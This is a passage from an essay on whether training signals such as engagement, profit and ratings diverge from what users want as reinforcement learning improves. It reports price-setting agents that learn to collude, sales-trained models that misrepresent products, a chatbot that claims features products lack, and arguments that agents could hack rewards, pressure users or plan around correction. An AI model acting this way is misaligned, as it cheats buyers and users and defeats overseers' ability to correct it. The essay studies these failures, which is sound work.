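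Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference was 0.16 (p = 0.02), though only 442 people answered that survey. The two-week group also met more people in person and felt better supported. Their emotional state, broader wellbeing and working hours did not change significantly.

The size of the effect is uncertain. A p-value of 0.03 is compatible with a true effect close to zero or nearly twice the estimate, and the researchers designed the study to detect effects of at least 0.3. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, but only 74% of the one-day group did. This difference could distort the comparison, though an analysis that adjusted for dropouts gave similar results. Participants also knew which group they were in, and those who had given up assistants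 for two weeks may have expected to feel more sociable.

About 8% of those in the two-week group who described their social lives said they had turned to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, for instance by asking relatives for recipes. If this is why loneliness fell, the training objective may have had little to do with it. An assistant trained only to give correct recipes would also replace these conversations, and would do so more often if its recipes were better. A reward for good answers leaves out the benefit of talking to relatives, but a cookbook would replace the same conversations.

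Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of having an assistant at all, not the effect of training it on users' reactions. To separate the two, researchers would have to give people assistants trained on different rewards and follow those people for months. Wen and colleagues made that kind of comparison for accuracy, but neither Zhao and colleagues nor Phang and colleagues made it for loneliness or dependence.

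### What companies say they optimise

Chai said in 2023 that it wanted its chatbots to keep users coming back. The developers of general assistants describe broader aims. In its 2025 descriptions of training, OpenAI mentions correctness, helpfulness, safety, users' approval and compliance with its published rules for model behaviour. It doesn't mention rewarding time spent or return visits, but it doesn't claim to list every signal or say how much each one counts. Sharma and colleagues write that human feedback remains central to training assistants, often alongside material generated from written principles.

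These statements don't show whether any leading assistant is now rewarded when its users return. Even if none is, usage can still influence a model. OpenAI looks at "usage patterns" as well as ratings in its trials before each release. If the company tends to release the versions that people use more, it is selecting for use, much as Krueger and colleagues' procedure selected among myopic learners, even though no single answer is rewarded for increasing use.

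OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction could help, depending on how the company measures it. It could ask Bob a year later, when he has had time to see the results, whether he is glad he took the assistant's advice about his job. If it instead counted how often he came back during that year, an assistant that gave him good advice once would score worse than one that left him needing to ask every day.

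## Profit and sales as the training signal

Bob spends money when he buys something, so a purchase ought to be better evidence of what he values than a click or a thumbs-up. If he pays £6 for a kit to mend his tap, he presumably expects it to be worth at least £6 to him. Profit also depends on what the shop spent on the kit, so training a system to maximise profit discourages waste.

Profit is a good measure of value when buyers know what they are getting, rivals can undercut a high price, and the firm pays for any damage it does. A hypothetical shop that makes £2 on each kit has four ways to make £4.

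| What the shop does | Price | Shop's cost | Worth to Bob | Profit | Bob's gain | Loss to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | £6 | £4 | £10 | £2 | £4 | £0 |
| Makes a better kit | £8 | £4 | £13 | £4 | £5 | £0 |
| Raises the price when its only rival closes | £8 | £4 | £10 | £4 | £2 | £0 |
| Sells a poor kit with a false description | £8 | £4 | £5 | £4 | −£3 | £0 |
| Dumps its waste in the river | £6 | £2 | £10 | £4 | £4 | £3 |

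Training on profit would treat the last four rows as equally good. But the price rise only moves £2 from Bob to the shop, the false description leaves him worse off than if he had bought nothing, and the dumping harms people who never visited the shop. If rivals, well-informed buyers and pollution fines made those three options unprofitable, the shop could earn more only by making a better or cheaper kit, so a stronger profit-maximiser would be good for Bob.

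De Biasio, Navarin and Jannach (2023), in *Economic Recommender Systems*, reviewed 135 papers on recommenders that pursue profit directly and found a similar division. Some of these systems earn more by suggesting things customers are more likely to want, for instance by not offering a second laptop to someone who has just bought one. Others push whatever has the highest margin. The reviewers warn that pushing too hard can destroy customers' trust and drive them away, and that favouring high margins may encourage sellers to raise prices.

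A company that harms its customers can lose their trust and, with it, profit, but only if they notice the harm and can go elsewhere. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, buyers of glossy products notice too late. Christiano's prediction that corporations will end up manipulating consumers also assumes that these protections fail.

### Sellers that learned to charge more

Competition protects buyers only if firms actually compete. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put two Q-learning sellers in a simulated market and rewarded each with its own profit. Each seller chose from 15 prices and could react to both sellers' prices from the previous period. The discount factor γ was 0.95, which gives a planning horizon of about 20 periods. Nobody told the sellers to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

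The researchers measured the outcome with an index they call the profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain index is 0 when the sellers earn what they would in a one-off contest where each sets its best price given the other's, and 1 when they earn as much as a single owner of both firms would. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, the average profit gain ranged from 70% to 90%. At one representative setting, it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

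Under the market's demand formula, competitive profit is about 0.223 per firm and monopoly profit about 0.337, so a profit gain of 85% means a profit of 0.320, 44% above the competitive level. Two sellers earn this by each charging about 1.77 instead of 1.47. By the standard measure of buyers' benefit for this kind of demand, buyers lose 0.26 in total, which is more than the 0.19 the two sellers gain between them.

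To find out why neither seller undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one to cut its price for a single period. The other seller responded by cutting its own price, which had been 1.78, by about 13%, however large the first cut was. Both prices had usually recovered after five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first seller's discounted profits by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable more than 95% of the time. The researchers concluded that the sellers had learned to collude, with each keeping its price high because the other would punish a cut.

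The profit gain depended heavily on planning ahead. When the researchers lowered γ to 0.35, it fell to 16%, not far above the 12% that the coarse price list could produce by itself. A long horizon can thus help sellers keep prices high, just as it can help a feed profit from changing its users.

### Would better learners compete harder?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers and found the same high prices and the same reaction to a price cut. They then switched off learning and found that forcing a seller to *raise* its price led to the same kind of price drop in 960 pairs, although a price rise does not threaten a rival.

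They also calculated the best response to each frozen rival. The one-period cut that Calvano and colleagues had tested was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but the best response would have raised a seller's profit by 17.5% on average. On this account, prices stayed high because the sellers had never found the more profitable strategy. A stronger learner might find it and start a price war that benefits buyers. But the rival would then adapt, and a calculation with frozen policies can't show where prices would settle.

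The two papers differ on how well the sellers responded to each other. Calvano and colleagues found that in about half the sessions at their representative setting, each seller was responding as well as it could to the other's usual prices, and that sellers in the remaining sessions were giving up very little profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found only one pair in 1,024 in which neither seller could do better. They trained their sellers for a fixed time with regular restarts, whereas Calvano and colleagues waited for behaviour to settle, which may explain part of the difference.

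Other evidence on better learning is also mixed. When Calvano and colleagues let three sellers experiment more, the profit gain rose from 64% to nearly 75%. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite an experiment in which myopic sellers also learned what they would have earned at prices they had not charged, and their prices fell to the competitive level. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives theoretical conditions under which Q-learning sellers keep prices high without any punishment. Buyers pay the high prices whether or not punishment sustains them, though the difference may matter to a court.

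### From simulations to petrol stations

At a typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' sellers needed about 850,000 periods to settle down. If prices changed every five minutes, that would take about eight years. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) calls Q-learning impractical for real-time learning in actual markets, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes there is no evidence that firms widely use it to set prices.

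Calvano and colleagues had already discussed slow learning in their 2020 paper. They pointed out that the sellers began to raise prices long before they finished learning, and that a firm could train its software in a simulation first. But collusion learned with one partner transfers poorly to another. When the researchers paired trained sellers that had not learned together, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. To collude, a firm's software would therefore have to do much of its learning in the real market, where mistakes cost money.

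The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes or faster reactions to rivals. Stations that do well may be more likely to buy software, so the researchers used adoption across each station's brand to estimate the effect of the software itself.

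Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), put the average rise in profit margins at about 15% in a summary with the same title. Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted the software, and by almost 40% compared with areas where none had. Weaker competition is the more likely explanation, because software that only cut costs or predicted demand better should also have helped stations without competitors.

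That is evidence of harm to drivers, but it doesn't show that RL caused the harm. Clark and Ershov say that many pricing programs use RL, but that the developers reveal little about how their software works. The study also can't show whether a better version of the same software would have raised prices further.

### Language models told to maximise profit

Language models largely avoid the problem of learning time. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used almost the same simulated market as Calvano and colleagues but had GPT-4 set the prices. Every period, each of two copies received recent prices and its own sales and profits, wrote notes for its next turn and chose a price. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperating with the other seller. Prices were well above the competitive level by the end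 of runs lasting only 300 periods.

Small changes in the wording of the instructions had large effects on prices. One version included repeated instructions not to undermine profitability, while the other included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to high prices, but the first led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. When the researchers replaced some of the models' notes with advice to avoid a price war, the models set higher prices. A later version of the paper reports similar results with the much newer GPT-5.2.

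OpenAI trained GPT-4 on human ratings, and the experimenters didn't train it on profits. A capable model can therefore reach collusive prices from an ordinary business instruction, without RL on profit.

These experiments used two sellers running the same model, which is the easiest case for collusion. Keppo, Li and colleagues varied the sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026). They used the open model DeepSeek-R1 and set each seller's planning horizon through its instructions.

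| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two with a long horizon | 22% |
| Two myopic | about 0% |
| One with a long horizon, one myopic | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning seller that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three with a long horizon | 36% |
| Four with a long horizon | 11% |
| Five with a long horizon | 3% |

Differences between sellers mostly weakened collusion, which fits the finding that margins at German stations rose only where every station had the software. A difference in ability did not weaken it. When a larger model faced a smaller one, prices were still 21% above the competitive level because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Fish and colleagues, however, report that their results hold when firms use different pricing agents. The danger to buyers seems greatest in markets with two or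 three similar, far-sighted sellers, where buyers already have the least protection.

### Advertisements trained on clicks

Meta has trained a language model on commercial results and tested it on real customers. Facebook offers advertisers a tool that rewrites their advertisements. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) collected past advertisements that differed only in their text and trained a reward model to predict which version people would click more often. They then used RL to train the writing model, AdLlama, to produce text that the reward model scored highly. They also penalized length because AdLlama tended to write advertisements that were too long.

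For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a version trained only to imitate selected examples. Both came from the same base model, so the test measures what training on clicks added.

| Outcome | Imitation model | AdLlama |
|---|---|---|
| Share of views that led to a click | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Versions of advertisements created per advertiser | 16.8 | 19.9 |

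The click rate rose by 6.7%, although the data are compatible with an increase of anywhere from under 1% to about 13%. Jiang and colleagues call this a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. They acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear training signal, and they report no effect on purchases.

Even purchases would be only a proxy for what customers gain. An advertisement for a bookshop might attract Bob by describing a book he would love or by hinting at a discount that doesn't exist, and either would count as a click. Advertisers must approve each text before it runs, which should catch obvious nonsense, but they also want clicks, so they are a poor safeguard against exaggeration. The study didn't measure whether the new text was less accurate, so it gives no evidence of harm, but it doesn't show that customers benefited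 either.

### Winning customers and misleading them

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) measured both success and deception. They trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts based on real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles. Another language model played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two competing messages. The simpler training method taught the models to imitate the messages most of the audience preferred. The second method also taught them to predict what the audience thought of each message.

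The table shows the results of the second method. A model with no advantage over its untrained version would win 50% of contests, and the gain is the number of percentage points above that. GPT-4o judged whether each message misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

| Task | Model | Gain over untrained version, points | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
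| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. The models also used populist language more often in the election messages and encouraged harmful behaviour more often in the social media posts.

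The paper's abstract makes sales and deception look more closely linked than they are. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is also a relative increase, from 2.3% of Llama's pitches to 2.6%. That is about three more deceptive pitches per thousand, while Llama won about 59 more contests per thousand after the same training. Even if every extra deceptive pitch won a sale it would otherwise have lost, deception would explain only about a twentieth of the gain. Most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps better writing, unless GPT-4o missed many deceptive pitches. Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation.

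Deception therefore looks more like an unwanted side effect of this training than the main source of its success, and a developer might be able to remove it without losing many sales. But a company that tracked only its sales would miss the deception.

El and Zou also tested the descriptions on people, who preferred the ones Llama wrote after training to the ones it wrote before in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). But the participants didn't buy anything, so they couldn't discover that a case wasn't silicone and return it. If the training signal had been profit after refunds, some of the false claims would have lowered it. Refunds still wouldn't penalize false claims that buyers never discover, or misleading election messages.

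### Agents that run a business

An agent running a whole business has to set prices, sell and deal with complaints. *Vending-Bench* (2025), a test from Andon Labs, has a language model run a simulated vending machine for a long period. Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the business well in its best run. In its shortest run, it failed to stock the machine, looked for a support team that didn't exist and decided to close the business. It later sent an emergency email complaining about unauthorised fees charged after the closure.

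*AutoVend* (2026) is a harder test, in which an agent supplies a network of machines from a shared warehouse and pays for each restocking visit. Four of the five language models tested did worse than a simple rule-based method of managing stock. In both tests, poor management can cost a business more than any trick would earn, so a better agent could make more money without treating customers any worse.

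These agents, like Fish and colleagues' price-setters, were only instructed to run a business well, not trained on profit. Calvano and colleagues' sellers are the clearest case of training on profit itself, whereas Meta trained on predicted clicks and El and Zou on the choices of a simulated audience. Further training on profit can change what a model has already learned about honesty, while an instruction to make money only competes with it.

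Suppose a developer trained an agent on the profits of a simulated vending business, and a machine took Bob's £2 without giving him a drink. The agent could refund him, or promise a refund and keep the £2. If Bob buys a drink every week at a profit of 50p, and would stop after a broken promise, the refund pays for itself in four weeks. If the simulated Bob keeps buying whatever happens, or the simulation ends after three weeks, training would favour the broken promise. The agent could learn to cheat customers even if honesty would be more profitable in the real business.

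## Methods for learning what people want, and whether they keep pace

If anyone could express what customers want as a number, the developer of that vending agent could reward it for that and avoid teaching it to cheat. The argument's third premise is that methods for expressing what people want as a number improve more slowly than RL does.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

Ordinary RL searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward under a given reward function. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, instead searches for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. If Bob leaves the feed whenever he sees a repair guide, the method produces a reward function that gives more reward for mending things than for scrolling.

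Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward would not change anyone's choices. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that a learner can remove the rest by watching a person in the right set of environments, provided the person always chooses what is best for their goals.

People often don't. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns goals into behaviour π, well or badly:

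p(R) = π

An observer sees only π. If Bob reads about celebrity quarrels until two in the morning, any of these explanations fits:

| What Bob might want | How he might choose |
|---|---|
| Celebrity quarrels | He picks what he wants most |
| Sleep | He gives in to temptation when he is tired |
| To avoid celebrity quarrels | He always picks what he wants least |
| Nothing in particular | He follows a fixed habit |

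Watching Bob for longer doesn't help, because all four explanations can predict everything he does. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goals and the planner. Pure habit is about as simple as possible, since the program only has to list what Bob does. Temptation, which most people would find more plausible, takes a longer program because the program must describe both his goals and his weaknesses. Any explanation also has an almost equally simple counterpart in which Bob has the opposite goals and pursues them perversely.

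Parts of this argument are only semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language and nobody has settled which languages are reasonable. If the argument is right, designers cannot use inverse RL to learn what people want, however powerful it becomes, unless they add *normative assumptions* about what counts as a mistake. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

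Even knowing what kind of mistake people make may not be enough to learn what they want. Behavioural research suggests that people discount the future *hyperbolically*, which can make them change their minds as a temptation gets closer. Suppose Bob divides the value of anything by one plus the number of hours he has to wait for it. At noon, he prefers a good morning worth 20 in 20 hours' time (20/21, or about 0.95) to another video worth 4 at midnight (4/13, or about 0.31). At midnight he prefers the video, because he can have its full value of 4 immediately, while the good morning is still eight hours away and counts for only 20/9, or about 2.2. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that inverse RL generally can't infer enough about the goals of such people to identify the best policy for them.

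These results support the third premise more firmly than any comparison of past progress could, because they would hold even if algorithms improved. But they apply only to a system that learns from behaviour alone.

### A button that people mean

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) made the normative assumption that Twitter users never click "See less often" on a notification they value. They then used these rare clicks to infer what more common signals mean.

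In an invented example, people click the button on 10% of the notifications they don't value and on none of those they do. If they click it on 4% of the notifications they open, they didn't value 40% of those and valued the other 60%. If they click it on only 1% of the notifications they reply to, they valued 90% of those. The platform can then rank items by the estimated chance that a user values them, and nobody has to choose weights for opens and replies by hand.

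The real model needed an extra step because people often open a notification to find out what it is before asking to see fewer like it, so opening one at first looked like a sign of dislike. The table gives some of the model's estimates, which started from an assumed 50% chance that a user valued any given notification.

| What the user did | Chance they valued it, ignoring this habit | Chance they valued it, allowing for this habit |
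|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 32% | 65% |
| Watched the video | 25% | 77% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |
| Stayed for more than 12 seconds | 25% | 95% |

Milli and colleagues fitted the model to three days of data from millions of users. They checked that its estimates looked sensible but did not compare them with what users said in surveys. The paper mentions angry replies and addictive videos as engagement that people may not value, yet the model treats a reply or a long stay as strong evidence of value. It would therefore count someone who can't stop reading upsetting posts, and never thinks to click the button, as a satisfied user.

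### Asking people

A platform can also ask users whether they are satisfied. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, the company that built OneRec. Under some videos, the app asks, "Are you satisfied with this video?", and users can answer that they are satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. Because the question interrupts people, it appears on only about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those produce a response. Kuaishou therefore gets less than one answer for every 10,000 views, but it gets a watch time for every view.

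The engineers train a small separate part of the ranker on these answers alone, because the clicks and watch times would swamp the answers if they were mixed into the same training data. The main part can use what the small part has learned but can't change it. An extra term in the main part's objective rewards it for placing satisfying videos above unsatisfying ones.

The engineers tested this for a week in two parts of the platform. Satisfied answers rose by 0.9% in one and 0.5% in the other, while dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time rose by about 0.5% in both, so paying more attention to what people said did not reduce engagement, at least over a week.

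However, the survey measures satisfaction only with individual videos. Bob can be satisfied with each of sixty videos and still regret the evening. The engineers also validated the answers by confirming that they matched users' behaviour. A survey showing that people were unhappy with the videos they watched longest would have done badly on that check, even though it would have been more useful.

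RL can also help measure what people want. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) describes a model, trained using techniques from RL, that infers from people's behaviour how satisfied they were with AI-written search summaries. Progress in RL can therefore speed up work on learning what people want as well as on optimising measured objectives.

Reward models turn surveys and ratings into a training signal for agents. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out the general plan, which separates learning *what* to achieve from learning *how* to achieve it. The reward model keeps learning from a user's feedback while RL trains the agent.

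One advantage claimed for reward modeling is that developers can plug in a more capable agent whenever RL improves. But this can widen the gap between the measured objective and what people want if the reward model doesn't improve too. In an Atari experiment, researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its score in the game fell sharply. People can correct the loopholes an agent finds if they keep giving feedback during training. Gao and colleagues found that a larger reward model can also delay the damage.

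The plan assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues admit that the second assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, but think that asking for an explanation restores it. Wen and colleagues' experiment is evidence against relying on explanations, because people accepted more wrong answers after RLHF made the supporting arguments more convincing.

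### Asking after the consequences

Someone who rates advice straight away has to guess how it will turn out, and an assistant can influence the guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with a shopping chatbot. A customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the customer has to ask about them. The customer's true score is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays £800 when a £600 television would have been suitable scores 0.75.

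The researchers first trained a small language model on ratings given at the end of each conversation. The model learned to say that products had features they lacked. As training continued, the ratings rose but the true score fell below zero, so customers would have been better off buying nothing.

In the alternative method, the judge gives a rating only after learning what happened. Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and letting people suffer bad ones would be wrong, so another language model simulates the purchase and its outcome. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to mislead, as long as the chatbot's claims can't affect the simulation's description of the product. With this feedback, the ratings and the true score rose together.

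They then tried both kinds of chatbot on 200 people.

| Outcome | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot.

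This is some of the best evidence that learning what people want can improve without a change to the RL algorithm. But the task was easy for hindsight, because the only consequence was whether a product had a listed feature. To simulate what would happen if Bob became a plumber, a model would need information about how such decisions usually turn out for people like him. The training ratings also came from a language model simulating the customer.

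### Judging the reasoning

Factored evaluation lets a judge examine how an expert reached an answer when nobody can wait for the outcome or simulate it. In Ought's example, one expert advises a patient against laser eye surgery because of possible complications, while another recommends it because it will pay for itself within ten years. The patient can't tell who is right, but he can ask which considerations come up in the ten most relevant Reddit posts and read the posts to check the answers. If one expert lists appearance, cost and complications, and another lists fraud and cancer, reading the posts tells him which expert to reward.

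Answers to several questions like this let him judge a fuller list of considerations, then a comparison of surgery and glasses on each of them, and finally the advice itself.

In 2019 language models could not answer such questions, so Ought tested the idea with people in every role. In one example, the judge had to decide whether Project Habakkuk, a wartime British plan to build an aircraft carrier out of wood pulp and ice, could have worked. Two experts who had read an article about the plan gave opposite answers to the judge, who had not read the article. Ought started with questions that have right answers and planned to move on to ones that depend on a person's preferences. It left open which questions people can break up in this way.

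Leike and colleagues proposed something similar with AI assistants as helpers. To get help judging a novel, a user might train one assistant to summarise the plot and another to assess the characters, both easier tasks. Those assistants could then help to train better ones, and so on. Leike and colleagues didn't know whether mistakes would build up along the chain. If each of five levels got 95% of its judgements right and nothing caught the errors, only 77% would be right at the top level.

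*Process supervision* applies the same thinking during training by rewarding each step of a solution instead of only the result. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues found that a reward model trained on people's ratings of individual steps was better at picking out correct solutions to mathematics problems than one trained on final answers. A plumber rating each step would mark an assistant down for not asking which metals Bob was joining, years before his pipes leaked. The method still depends on the judge recognising which steps are good.

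### Feeds that take instructions

Platforms could also let people say what they want in ordinary language. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes that users type requests to their feed, and that the app list these requests with controls for strengthening or weakening each one. Bob could then ask for fewer celebrity quarrels even while he keeps clicking on them, and the feed would be guided by what Kleinberg and colleagues would call his reflective side.

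People may not know what to ask for. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a method that ranks posts by the values they express, without using the platform's engagement scores. In one study, the weight given to each value came from a survey of the user's own values. In another, users set the weights with sliders, because the values people live by may differ from what they want to read about.

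Such tools already exist on a small scale. According to *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, people can choose from tens of thousands of custom feeds, some of which have tens of thousands of users. Feng et al. (2025), in *PILOT*, describe Bonsai, a tool that turns a goal written in ordinary language into a process for finding and ranking posts on the social network Bluesky. They point out that the user still has to specify the goal and check the result. This is easy if Bob asks for fewer quarrels, but becoming better informed is an open-ended goal, and he may not be able to tell whether the feed has achieved it.

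### What language models already understand

A feed can follow such a request only if the software understands it, and language models now usually do. This raises a serious objection to the third premise, because if systems learn what people mean as they become more capable, understanding may not lag at all. Leike and colleagues suggested in 2018 that an agent might need concepts such as fairness and cooperation to be effective in the world, and that people could then explain their intentions to it with much less effort.

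The objection also weakens the result about inverse RL. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of writing in which people call each other foolish, tempted, misled or wise. That writing contains many of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be missing from behaviour, so it gives a model good grounds for inferring that Bob is tired rather than perversely pursuing the opposite of his goals.

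Leading developers now depend on this kind of understanding to train models in ways that could not have worked for the boat in the lagoon. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why its model should act in certain ways, although it kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of how its models should behave. The company reasons that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, and it is exploring ways to teach them why its principles matter.

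However, a system can know what people want without being trained to pursue it. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the example of someone who watches Ahmed queue for ice cream. The observer learns what Ahmed wants and how to get ice cream, but this alone doesn't make the observer want to join the queue or help Ahmed. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that a model often called an attack on a software project harmful when asked about it separately, but in the test it carried out the attack just as often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person as when it wasn't told this.

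Anthropic's constitution also includes a safeguard in case the model's understanding of what people want isn't enough. When aims conflict, the model should generally give priority to not undermining human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

Developers can use a model's understanding by having it judge another model's answers. Better models should make better judges. But RL trains the model being judged to get good verdicts, and a more capable model may also be better at finding the judge's mistakes. The question is still whether judging improves faster than the ability to find those mistakes, and a test of moral knowledge doesn't measure that.

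The objection therefore refutes the premise as it is usually stated. Machines' understanding of what people want has improved greatly since 2019, largely because of general progress in AI. The premise is still plausible if it is about getting systems to act on that understanding when their reward favours something else.

### Rewards taken from the world

Some researchers want training to depend less on human judgement. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that having people rate an agent's actions before seeing the consequences limits what it can learn, because it can't discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. The same objection applies to process supervision. Silver and Sutton propose *grounded rewards*, which are signals from the agent's environment such as exam results, heart rate or carbon dioxide levels. A person's report that a cake tasted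 good also counts, since it measures a consequence.

They accept that pursuing any single signal would not give people a system they could steer. Their solution is a neural network that chooses and combines signals to suit the user's goal. If Bob asks to get fitter, the reward might be

reward = w₁ × hours of sleep + w₂ × steps taken − w₃ × resting heart rate

The agent learns to raise this number, while Bob's reports of how satisfied he is adjust the weights. If it pushes him to walk 20,000 steps a day and he says he is exhausted, w₂ goes down. Silver and Sutton suggest that a little human feedback could guide a lot of independent learning this way. If they are right, methods for learning what people want could keep pace with better reinforcement learning even though human feedback is scarce.

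Byrnes thinks the plan would fail. If "steps" means steps recorded by a tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. A powerful enough agent could force Bob to exercise and stop him from switching it off. If his satisfaction affects the reward, the agent could pressure him into reporting that he is satisfied. Byrnes thinks adjusting the weights would not help if every possible combination of signals rewards something dangerous.

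He adds that an agent plans using its own learned estimate of what is rewarding, which may be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Developers normally deal with such problems by switching the agent off, changing the reward and retraining it. Byrnes calls this a great approach for today but expects it to fail once agents can foresee the correction and plan around it. Rewarding only short-term results might reduce the danger, but it would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

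Silver discussed this kind of danger in a podcast that Byrnes quotes. He imagines a system that is told to make paperclips but changes course when it notices people's distress. He says he doesn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe will take an enormous amount of research.

The two sides are partly discussing different agents. The paint shaker is an ordinary proxy failure, and Bob would probably notice that he was no fitter and complain. Byrnes's more alarming cases require an agent that can overpower or deceive the person correcting it, and he supports them with reasoning rather than experiments. But the proposal still leaves Bob's reported satisfaction as the final standard, and users' ratings have well-known faults. Liang and colleagues' results suggest that Silver and Sutton are right to prefer feedback on consequences to feedback on predictions, but they don't show that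 such feedback would stay reliable if the agent could influence it.

The plan would also weaken the objection based on language models' understanding. Byrnes accepts that the apparent kindness of today's language models is some evidence of good behaviour, because they take many of their habits from human writing. Silver and Sutton's agents would instead learn mostly from their own experience. Silver now leads a company built on this idea, Ineffable Intelligence. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, announced that the investment firm Sequoia is backing the company.

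One reader of Byrnes's post suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking before they can build extremely capable systems, so capabilities could not advance that far without progress on reward hacking. Byrnes replied that companies would probably soon correct the dishonesty of models such as o3 by ordinary means, but he worried about future systems that rely much more on RL.

### Comparing the two speeds

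In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes complains that hardly anyone is thinking hard about what rewards advanced RL agents should have. Even if that is true, a small field can advance quickly, so the amount of effort doesn't show whether methods for learning what people want are keeping pace with RL. Benchmarks don't show this either, because a ten-point gain on a test of game-playing can't be compared with a ten-point gain on a test of predicting human ratings.

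A fair comparison would combine old and new versions of both technologies and measure how each combination affects people. In this invented example, the numbers are Bob's considered ratings out of 10 after a year of using each system.

| | Reward learned with 2019 methods | Reward learned with 2026 methods |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 RL algorithm | 5 | 6 |
| 2026 RL algorithm | 4 | 8 |

Better RL makes things worse for Bob when the reward is learned the old way. But both methods improved, and his verdict rose from 5 to 8, so reward learning kept pace with RL. If the two new methods together had scored 4.5, reward learning would have improved too slowly to prevent a loss. The researchers would have to give each system the same computing power and base model. They would also have to keep Bob's final verdict out of the training data, or they would be measuring how well each system had learned to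 please him.

Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Chai measured whether people were better off, and Liang and colleagues didn't compare weaker and stronger RL algorithms.

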